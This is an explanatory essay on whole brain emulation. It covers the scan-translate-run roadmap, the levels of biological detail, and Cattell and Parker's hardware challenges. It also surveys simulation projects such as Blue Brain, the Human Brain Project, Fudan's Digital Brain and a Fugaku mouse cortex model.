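# Whole brain emulation: why it is hard, and whether uploads could arrive before human-level AI

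## What brain emulation means and how it differs from building AI from scratch

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original would. Nobody has yet done this for any animal to the field's own standard. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

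An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills. De novo AI, such as today's chatbots, is AI that people design or train without copying any individual brain. An upload could do everything the original person did and still leave open whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person. Philosophers disagree about both questions (Chalmers 2014, *Mind Uploading*).

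### Neurons, synapses and what changes them

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses, so the timing and frequency of the spikes carry the message. But in the roundworm *C. elegans*, only a few neurons seem to spike, and many of the rest appear to use graded voltages, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

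A synapse is a contact where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, meaning how much they change that likelihood. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

Plasticity is change in synapses and wiring, and neuroscientists think it underlies learning and memory. The popular slogan is "cells that fire together wire together," but the timing of their firing also matters. A book excerpt in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes how the neuroscientist Henry Markram studied the effect by varying the delay between the spikes of two connected neurons.

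Neuromodulation is slower and broader. Chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine adjust many neurons at once, so one circuit can perform different computations in different situations. The essay *Scale without mechanism* makes this point against models built from very simple neurons. A wiring map does not show which neuromodulatory state a circuit is in.

### Emulation and simulation

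Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing. Software that emulates an old computer tracks the bits in that computer's memory and the steps of its processor, but not the voltages in its circuits, because they make no difference to what a program does. A brain emulation would likewise reproduce the causal processes inside the brain at a chosen level of detail, while a simulation need only reproduce the results.

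The roadmap formally defines simulation and emulation in a footnote. Suppose a system has an internal state $x(t)$ that changes by the rule $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and that its output is $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A second system, with its own update rule $F$ and output rule $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if $F$ is also the same as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a model whose internal dynamics are wrong but whose output rule corrects for the errors.

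The strict version does not fit brains well, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Even a very good copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, and many different brains could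 have written the same pages.

The term "brain simulator" has no settled meaning, and even Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, uses it inconsistently. He calls language models brain simulators "in a sense" in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but denies that they are in *Building Brains on a Computer* because their architecture is unlike a brain's. The first usage fits the survey's own definition, which requires a simulation to match only the outputs.

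### Scan, translate, run

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three stages. The first is scanning, in which technicians chemically preserve the brain, cut it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and image all of it, which destroys the brain. The images must be sharp enough to trace the thinnest fibres, and ideally they also indicate what each part does. Chalmers describes two gentler routes. Tiny devices could each learn to imitate a single neuron and then replace it, or a scanner could record a living brain down to its synapses. Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of such a scanner.

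The second stage, translation, turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in lost data and traces each cell through the stack of images. It then has to identify the synapses and cell types and estimate values the images don't show directly, such as the strength of a given synapse. Those values go into equations that describe how neurons behave. The post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulation needs both a working model of the parts and the wiring of the particular brain, and that even a perfect version of one is useless without the other.

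In the third stage, a computer runs the resulting model. This requires memory, processing power and fast communication between processors. The model also needs a virtual or robotic body, and surroundings for that body to sense and act on, because without them it would produce no behaviour to compare with the original brain's.

The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues divides the work differently, into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment. It adds recording from living animals. Researchers still don't know how much of a neuron's function they can deduce from images alone, which was also an open question in 2008. Recordings provide information that the wiring leaves out, such as firing rates, and are later used to test the model. They have to be made before the scan, because the scan kills the animal. Datasets that combine activity and wiring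 from one individual are exceptionally rare.

### How much detail is enough

A copy of a brain could in principle reproduce it at any level of detail, from broad mental functions down to single particles. The roadmap lists eleven levels, adapted from a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

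| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, wired as is typical for the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
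| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
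| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Level 4 models tend to use point neurons, which represent the whole cell as one electrical unit and leave out its shape. Level 5 models use multi-compartment neurons, which divide the cell into connected parts, each with its own voltage.

Near the top of the ladder, a modeller needs little computing power but must understand what brain areas compute, which nobody does in full. Near the bottom, the physics is familiar, but the data and computation required are enormous and perhaps unachievable. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about models further up the ladder, and two thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, even if mature ones could work with less detail. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing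 an individual brain, and level 6 or further down to be probably necessary for capturing everything that neurons compute.

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, the finer details stop mattering. Engineers can model a computer's logic operations without following every electric current, but they can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because these keep altering the large flow. Brains may resemble the fluid, since experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron. However, this shows only that individual neurons can matter, not that individual molecules do, so it doesn't rule out emulation at levels 4 to 6. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists. They expected trial and error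 on small pieces of nervous system to settle the matter. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question.

They do propose a working standard, called a "minimal brain emulation". The comparison below shows it alongside the next grade down on their scale.

| Property | One grade short | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
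| Wiring | Statistical rules, or a partial connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Coverage | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | Some variety among neurons | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | Rules such as those based on spike timing | Full plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Multi-compartment neurons |
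| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A model that met every requirement would only qualify as a candidate, and experiments would still have to measure how faithfully it matched a real animal. The standard is also stricter than the workshop's consensus, since it excludes the point neurons typical of level 4. Its details are not settled. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* repeats the list for general readers but requires only millisecond resolution, which is a thousand times coarser.

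The survey separately defines a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. A model can meet this threshold and still fall well short of an emulation. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model with more than 127,400 of a fruit fly's roughly 139,000 brain neurons (about 91%), but they used point neurons and left out most neuromodulation.

Public confusion on this point grew in September 2026, when *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Within days, people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) checked the available code and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the demo of a fly playing Beat Saber, a rhythm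 game, said that it was overtrained on one song, failed on others and made little use of what the fly "saw". Most of the demos that Mineault could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

### From worm to human

Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to start with a worm or an insect and progress to mice, larger mammals and finally people, though each step is much harder than the last.

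| Animal | Neurons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Brain of one adult female |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | Brain |

The fly figure is a count by Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, who also mapped some 50 million synapses between those neurons. The human figure is much less certain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains, which supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made that lower count, still defended the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because the highest and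 lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of about 1.6, while a human brain has some 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

### Copying a brain and training an AI

Copying a brain is attractive because it might not require anyone to know how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. If both are right, memory and reasoning should emerge even if the modellers cannot explain them. They concede that some understanding is necessary, because researchers must know which data to collect and how to tell whether the model is working.

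In 2008, emulation seemed to have a clear advantage over AI. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" said that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. Modern training methods have removed much of that advantage. A language model starts with random internal settings and predicts the next word in a text. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the settings to reduce the error. This process repeats many times and, like emulation, doesn't require a theory of intelligence. In 2025, Schons wrote that such models had surpassed people in many cognitive tasks.

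The two routes still differ in where the structure comes from. Training can settle on any internal arrangement that gives good outputs. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* compares this to an aeroplane, which flies without feathers or flapping. Emulation has to copy the arrangement that evolution and one individual's life produced. A successful upload would therefore start with that person's skills, memories and temperament, whereas a trained system has only what its designers and training data gave it.

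AI developers can gather text from the internet, but the data for an emulation come from living animals and preserved tissue, through slow and expensive laboratory work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. The workforce is also small; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

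## Cattell and Parker on why emulating a brain is difficult

Even a perfect description of a brain would need a machine to run it. Rick Cattell and Alice Parker reviewed that engineering problem in "Challenges for Brain Emulation: Why is it so Difficult?" (2012), published in *Natural Intelligence*, the magazine of the International Neural Network Society. They use "emulation" for any large hardware or software model of neurons. By Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition, the six projects Cattell and Parker compared were building brain-like networks rather than emulations.

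The projects took three approaches. Blue Brain, in Switzerland, ran software on a supercomputer. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, networked many small digital processors, each simulating about 1,000 neurons. Others, including Stanford's Neurogrid and the European FACETS project, built analogue circuits whose currents and voltages behave like those in a neuron, so no processor has to calculate them.

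### The complexity of single neurons

Signals arriving on a neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive them, can combine to more or less than their sum, cancel one another or set off small local spikes. Some signals also travel backwards into the dendrites, and a synapse's effect may depend on its position along the dendrite. Cattell and Parker considered it an open question how much of this a model must include.

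The choice of neuron model largely determines the computing cost. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 tracks the currents through ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane. It takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13:

$$v' = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I$$

$$u' = a(bv - u)$$

Here $v$ is the voltage across the membrane in millivolts, $u$ is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down, and $I$ is the incoming current. When $v$ rises above 30, the neuron has spiked, and the model resets $v$ to $c$ and adds $d$ to $u$. With suitable values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, these equations reproduce all 20 firing patterns that Izhikevich surveyed.

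But this is a point neuron, with no dendrites. Blue Brain used multi-compartment neurons, with Hodgkin–Huxley equations for each compartment. It needed about 8,000 processors to run 10,000 rat neurons at a tenth of their natural speed.

Analogue circuits avoid this problem and can run thousands of times faster than real neurons. Their results vary with manufacturing flaws and surrounding conditions. Cattell and Parker did not worry much about this, because biological neurons vary too. They were less sure that a circuit with a fixed structure could capture everything a neuron does.

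They also suggested that more intricate wiring between simple neurons might make up for the detail they leave out. That could work for building an intelligent machine, but it helps less with copying a brain, because the modeller would have to know what each dendrite computes before replacing it with a group of simpler units.

### The number of neurons

Cattell and Parker put the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at tens of billions of neurons and a quadrillion synapses. Other reviews give lower figures. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the cortex at about 16 billion neurons, and *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron and 0.15 quadrillion in total. However, the cortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Cattell and Parker's main calculation covered the cortex and the thalamus, a relay centre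 beneath it, and used 40 billion neurons, less than half the number in the whole brain.

The table divides those 40 billion neurons by the capacity of four chips that they described.

| Chip | Neurons per chip | Chips for 40 billion neurons | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker (digital) | About 18,000 | 2.2 million | The shape of the cell |
| Neurogrid (analogue) | About 65,000 | 600,000 | Plasticity, and a separate strength for each synapse |
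| Spikey, from FACETS (analogue) | 8, with 16,000 inputs each | 5 billion | Capacity: it can hold 512 neurons, but only with 256 inputs each |
| NeuroDyn (analogue) | 4 | 10 billion | Connections: 12 synapses per chip |

Neurogrid needs the fewest chips partly because a single circuit simulates all of a neuron's synapses of a given type. Sharing circuits this way would be a poor tradeoff for an upload, because differences in strength between individual synapses probably store much of what a person has learned.

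The size of an all-software project depends on the largest supercomputer it can get, so it has no chip count of its own. Blue Brain was already straining one of the largest supercomputers of its day.

### The density of connections

According to Cattell and Parker, an average cortical neuron has about 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. An engineer can give each connection its own wire or let many connections take turns on shared wires.

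A cortical column is a small cylinder of cortex with about 10,000 neurons. The rat column that Blue Brain modelled was about 0.5 millimetres wide and 2.5 millimetres tall. If each neuron has 10,000 inputs, a column has 100 million connections in half a cubic millimetre. Even if 99% of them stay within the column, as Cattell and Parker supposed for the sake of argument, a million connections lead out and about as many lead in.

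A chip has only a few flat layers for wires. In *How to Make a Billion Connections*, Bailey and Hammerstrom (1986) calculated that directly wiring a million simple processing units, with 1,000 connections each, on a chip with three metal layers would take 92 square metres of silicon. The memory for all the connection strengths would have filled only 0.2 square metres. Wires push the units apart, so the wires have to be longer, which takes up still more room.

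A rough calculation shows why a third dimension helps. Suppose each unit connects to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the wires have width $w$, and the units are a distance $s$ apart.

- **On a flat chip**, the neighbours lie within about $\sqrt{k}$ spacings. The wires for each unit cover an area of about $k \cdot \sqrt{k}\,s \cdot w$, which has to fit into the available area, $s^2$. Solving for $s$ gives an area per unit proportional to $k^3w^2$.
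- **In a solid block**, the neighbours lie within about $k^{1/3}$ spacings. The wires fill a volume of about $k \cdot k^{1/3}s \cdot w^2$, which has to fit into $s^3$. The volume per unit is then proportional to $k^2w^3$.

Going from 1,000 connections per unit to the brain's 10,000 therefore takes 1,000 times the area on a chip, but only 100 times the volume in a block. Scaling up Bailey and Hammerstrom's result this way gives roughly 900 square metres of chip for one cortical column, which in the brain is smaller than a grain of rice. They assumed wires one micron wide. With wires a twentieth as wide, the chip would still need about two square metres, though extra layers would reduce this further.

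Engineers had recognised this problem long before 2012. According to *Training a Limited-Interconnect, Synthetic Neural IC*, even the chips that engineers then foresaw could not provide the wiring for just a few thousand highly connected neurons. Cattell and Parker thought that direct wiring would be unworkable on any chip with more than a few dozen neurons if each neuron had 10,000 inputs and outputs.

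They also appealed to Rent's rule, a pattern engineers have observed in computer circuits. In the form given by *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, the number of connections leaving a block of circuitry grows as $aN^b$, where $N$ is the amount of computation inside and $b$ is the Rent exponent. A higher exponent means more long-distance wiring. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) estimated the exponent at 0.75 to 0.78 for the human brain and 0.73 for a benchmark chip.

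By this measure, the brain's wiring is barely more complex than the chip's, and much of the difference between them is in the space available for wires. The edge of a flat block grows as $N^{0.5}$, while the surface of a solid one grows as $N^{0.67}$. If a network with an exponent of 0.75 grows a millionfold, the number of wires crossing each unit of boundary rises about 32-fold on a chip and about threefold in a solid. However, the human estimates come from scans of connections between brain regions, so they are weak evidence about single neurons. Cattell and Parker cited the study in one place as evidence of many long-range connections, and in another as a sign that most connections might be fairly local.

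Because of these limits, most of the hardware projects sent signals from many neurons over shared wires, at least over longer distances. When a neuron spikes, its chip sends out a small packet containing only that neuron's address. Routers then use a table to look up which neurons should receive it. In Bailey and Hammerstrom's comparison, a grid with shared wires needed about a thirtieth of the area of direct wiring.

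Sharing creates its own problems. Synapses are sensitive to timing, but packets can arrive at unpredictable moments, so designers have to add delays or reserve capacity. Most of these networks also transmit only the fact that a spike occurred, not smaller changes in voltage. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether this omission matters in the cortex, but it would matter in the roundworm, where most neurons appear not to spike. On an analogue chip, the circuits that convert signals and decode addresses can be much larger than the artificial neuron they serve.

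The traffic is also enormous. If each neuron in the column fires 10 times a second, the network has to make a billion deliveries a second. For 40 billion neurons the figure is

$$4\times10^{10} \times 10 \times 10^4 = 4\times10^{15}.$$

Cattell and Parker printed a total of $4\times10^{14}$ per second, ten times too low on their own assumptions. The corrected figure, $4\times10^{15}$, is closer to the whole-brain estimate of about $10^{16}$ per second in the University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain*. The corrected figure is five million times the 800 million packets a second that Cattell and Parker gave for US internet traffic. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because routers can copy one packet to many destinations near the end of its journey. SpiNNaker's designers had some evidence that their network could handle a billion neurons with 1,000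 synapses each. Cattell and Parker concluded that packet networks might reach human scale, but that nobody had demonstrated it.

### Plasticity

A brain's synapses and wiring keep changing, so an engineer has to build a network that can rewire itself while it runs. Cattell and Parker considered this one of the hardest challenges, partly because neuroscientists did not fully understand the rules that govern these changes.

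In an all-software model, a programmer can freely change the learning rule, add connections or delete neurons, but running detailed software is slow and expensive. Packet networks are nearly as flexible, because a separate program can edit the tables that store connections and their strengths. That program has to keep up with billions of neurons, and Cattell and Parker asked whether it could be split across many processors. With direct wiring, some of the learning has to happen in the circuits themselves. FACETS built one timing-based learning rule into its chips, but nobody had a practical way to grow new wires on a finished chip.

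Cattell and Parker wrote that, by general agreement, a brain model with fixed connections would not produce intelligence. That now looks too strong, since language models perform most tasks with weights that stay fixed after training. Still, a person's emulation with fixed connections could not form lasting memories, which would be a serious defect.

The review also says that glia, the brain's main non-neuronal cells, may play a role in learning and are much more numerous than neurons. But *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the number of non-neuronal cells at about 84 billion, roughly the same as the number of neurons. If a model had to include glia, even this lower count would roughly double the number of cells it needed.

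### Power use

Cattell and Parker estimated that the brain runs on about 25 watts, the top of the 15 to 25 watt range given in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. They considered analogue circuits the most promising way to approach that efficiency. An analogue FACETS wafer used about one nanojoule (a billionth of a joule) to pass a signal across a synapse, less than a small digital processor used for a single instruction.

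At $4\times10^{15}$ deliveries a second, however, one nanojoule per delivery adds up to four megawatts, or 160,000 times the brain's consumption. Using this much power also makes it hard to copy the brain's three-dimensional layout. Stacking circuits would shorten the wires but make heat harder to remove, whereas the brain has blood vessels throughout that both fuel and cool it.

### How far away they thought it was

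Cattell and Parker concluded that "we are a long way from a working artificial brain." How far depended on how detailed the simulated neurons were. Blue Brain had simulated 10,000 detailed neurons, or one in four million of the 40 billion in Cattell and Parker's calculation. (They printed a percentage equal to less than one in a billion, apparently by mistake.) An IBM simulation with much simpler neurons had reached 1.6 billion, or one in 25.

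Their recommendations depended on the timescale. In the short term they favoured software for experiments on small networks, because researchers can change it easily. In the medium term they thought a system like SpiNNaker was the most likely to reach the size of a whole brain, though it might not behave like one. In the long term they saw analogue circuitry, made of tiny components that could assemble and rewire themselves, as the only way to combine realism with scale. Parker, who led a project to build artificial neurons from carbon nanotubes and similar materials, had a stake in that last judgement.

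SpiNNaker reached its planned size of a million processors, enough to simulate networks about 1% the size of the human brain, according to *SpiNNaker 2* (2019). *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) puts its capacity at roughly a billion neurons. But software has scaled further than Cattell and Parker expected. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations with simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain, run on large clusters of graphics processors. Their survey identifies memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits at mammalian scale, ahead of raw processing power, which supports the 2012 concern about connections.

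### The missing brain

Cattell and Parker concentrate on building and running networks, and none of their five challenges concerns getting data from a real brain. They refer readers to Sandberg and Bostrom for brain mapping. By contrast, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) includes scanning and translation among the technologies that emulation requires.

Blue Brain assigned its connections at random, using statistics on how often different types of rat neuron connect, so its model matched no actual rat. IBM's wiring was also an approximation. Cattell and Parker pointed out that without the real wiring data, it was hard to identify any particular function in Blue Brain's column, and that nobody knew how to prove that an artificial network behaved like a biological one.

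They also called the initial configuration of an artificial brain an unsolved problem, meaning the connections, synaptic strengths and firing thresholds it would need before it began to learn. They had in mind a machine that develops from an immature state, as a child does. An upload would start as an adult, so its makers could skip development but would have to get all of those values from one person's brain.

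## Large brain simulation projects and the surveys that compared them

By 2010 the label "artificial brain" covered machines with little in common, and the AI researchers Hugo de Garis, Ben Goertzel and colleagues compared them in a two-part survey. *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I* (de Garis, Chen and colleagues, 2010) covered large-scale simulations, which are networks of model neurons, and *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* (2010) covered cognitive architectures, which are programs organised around mental functions such as memory and perception.

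Part II sorted the architectures into four categories, including symbolic ones such as ACT-R, in which explicit rules act on stored facts, and "emergentist" ones such as DeSTIN, whose designers expect useful behaviour to arise from many simple learning units. The comparison focused on how closely each program's internal structures and dynamics correspond to processes in the brain.

Cognitive architectures are at level 1 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder and copy nothing from an individual brain, so brain simulations matter more for emulation. But the simulations were also hard to compare with each other, because the leading projects of the period excelled at different things, such as the number of neurons, the detail of each neuron or the speed of the simulation.

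### Blue Brain and the quarrel over a cat's brain

Blue Brain began in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), under Henry Markram. He reasoned that a model with enough biological detail "would behave like a real brain," according to the Bend Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life*. EPFL agreed to buy a $10 million supercomputer for the work. The first runs used 25,000 simple neurons and took 60 seconds. Markram told Computerwoche, in *Blue brain power*, that even 1,000 neurons would previously have taken weeks on a computer cluster.

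The team then moved to the detailed, multi-compartment neurons that Cattell and Parker described. By 2008 it had modeled one column of rat cortex, and in 2011 it announced a "virtual slice" of a million neurons. Many neuroscientists were unimpressed. One critic told the Bend Bulletin that the slice's output was "just random activity."

IBM, meanwhile, pursued larger simulations. In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team presented one that approached a cat's brain in its numbers of neurons and synapses, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The cat brain cliff notes* (2009). DARPA, the US defence research agency, was funding the work with about $21 million. It ultimately wanted a chip with 10 billion neurons and a trillion synapses that would draw less than a kilowatt and fit into two litres, according to IT World Canada. DARPA's goal was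 therefore a new kind of computer rather than a copy of a cat's brain.

Within days, Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the presentation a "scam" and a "hoax," as eWeek reported in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. He objected that IBM had used point neurons, with no branches, no detailed ion channels and "totally trivial synapses." But Modha had said before the announcement that the system was not functionally as powerful as a cat's brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes both men.

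So they agreed that IBM had not reproduced what a cat's brain does, but disagreed about whether a network should be named after an animal just because it has about as many neurons. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* similarly framed the dispute as a question of what it means to model a cat brain, and noted that both groups' models ran far slower than real time.

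Markram was right that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic than IBM's. But his argument also counts against his own project, because Blue Brain didn't reproduce the wiring of an individual rat any more than IBM reproduced that of an individual cat. His forecasts were no more careful than the publicity he attacked. Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not* accused him of hypocrisy because he had said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years." No such brain had been built when that period ended in 2019.

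The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. Its *Press Resources* give a final tally of 70 million neurons modelled, as many as in a whole mouse brain, and 88 billion synapses, or about 1,260 per neuron. The project's published rat models were smaller. The largest that Schons mentions had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's brain by his figures.

The Blue Brain Project declared its mission accomplished, meaning that it had overcome most of the obstacles to the "semi-automated algorithmic reconstruction of model mouse brains," according to its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* explains that the algorithms lay out the brain's regions and then fill each one with cells at the densities and in the distributions typical of that region. This is an achievement for a science short of data, and the team released its tools and models to other researchers. However,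 the result is a typical mouse brain, so the method would not be enough for an upload, which has to reproduce a particular brain.

### Building hardware for speed

SpiNNaker and Neurogrid, two of the purpose-built machines that Cattell and Parker compared, were designed to run these simulations faster. Neurogrid's sixteen chips simulated about a million neurons in real time. Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford chose analogue circuits for Neurogrid to save energy. Boahen was following the engineer Carver Mead, who correctly predicted in 1990 that the computers of the late 2000s would use 10 million times more energy per instruction than the brain uses per synaptic activation. Boahen recalled the prediction in New Electronics' *Electronics technology is supporting attempts to model the brain*.

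Both machines run whatever network a researcher loads onto them. They made simulation faster or cheaper but contributed no data about what the network should contain.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram next proposed scaling Blue Brain up to a human brain. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, and it started in 2013. It was supposed to receive €1 billion over a decade. It got €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

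The Human Brain Project's goals were in dispute from the start. Markram had talked about building a human brain, but the project's formal goal, as summarised in 2012, was to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research, which would lead to better understanding, new treatments and brain-like computing. It could meet that goal in full without simulating anyone's brain. In 2014, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter demanding an overhaul, according to an unsigned web page, *Scientists spent 300 million simulating brains*. Markram later stopped being director.

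The Human Brain Project did well against its formal goal. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project reaches a successful conclusion* reports that its researchers produced over 3,000 publications and more than 160 free digital tools. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that a panel of independent scientists, writing for the European Commission in 2024, came to a "strongly positive conclusion," but EBRAINS is the research infrastructure that the project created, so it has an interest in the verdict. The project failed to achieve Markram's ambition, because it ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain built from cellular data.

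### A network with 86 billion neurons

Matching the human brain's neuron count turned out to be one of the easier targets. Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* describes how neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's institute scaled a simplified model of the cortex and thalamus, without plasticity, up to 100 billion neurons. The fullest attempt since then is the Digital Brain, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) built it at Fudan University in Shanghai and describe it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*.

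The model starts from brain scans of one person, the paper's corresponding author, Jianfeng Feng. Lu and colleagues divided his brain into 23,863 small blocks, called voxels, and gave each a number of neurons proportional to its volume of grey matter. About 80% of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. They estimated the probability of a connection between any two voxels using a type of MRI that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. They then drew the individual connections at random according to these probabilities.

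The neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, a common type of point neuron. In its basic form, the voltage $V$ across the cell's membrane follows

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I,$$

where $I$ is the incoming current, $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and $g$ is the rate at which charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and $V$ resets.

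Nobody can measure trillions of synaptic strengths in a living person, so Lu and colleagues estimated them using a smaller network of 200 million neurons. They calculated the blood-oxygen signal that an MRI scanner would have picked up from this network, and adjusted its synaptic strengths until the signal followed Feng's real one. To keep the problem manageable, they assumed that all neurons of the same type in the same voxel draw their strengths from one shared distribution. They then drew the full network's strengths at random from the fitted distributions.

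The simulation ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

At rest, the model's blood-oxygen signal correlated with the real one at 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match, but this is less impressive because the model had been tuned to that signal. In a harder test, one of the researchers looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers fitted the model's primary visual area to the scan, left the rest of the brain at its resting settings and let the activity spread. The average correlation fell to 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with the real ratings at 0.575.

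That is better than chance, but it comes from one person and 30 trials. The model's input was also a reconstruction of how a real visual cortex had already responded, rather than a picture.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's limits. Its simulated cortical neurons have about 1,000 inputs each, while real ones may have as many as 10,000. The scans show that two places are connected but not which way signals travel between them. The model has no delays at its synapses and no learning.

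They found that any larger network built from the same fitted distributions gives a highly consistent blood-oxygen signal, and they present this as a strength. But if 200 million neurons can match the scan about as well as a network 430 times larger, then matching the scan is no evidence that the other 85.8 billion simulated neurons behave like those in Feng's brain.

### A mouse cortex in finer detail

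In November 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated fewer neurons in much more detail. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues modeled the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their model has 9 to 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and hundreds of compartments per neuron. Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, GeekWire (2025) reported. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

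Even these neurons are simplified. The *Publication* page for Neulite, the simulation software, specifies a "perisomatic" model, in which the active ion channels sit in and around the cell body and the dendrites conduct signals passively. The simulated dendrites therefore cannot produce the small local spikes that occur in real ones.

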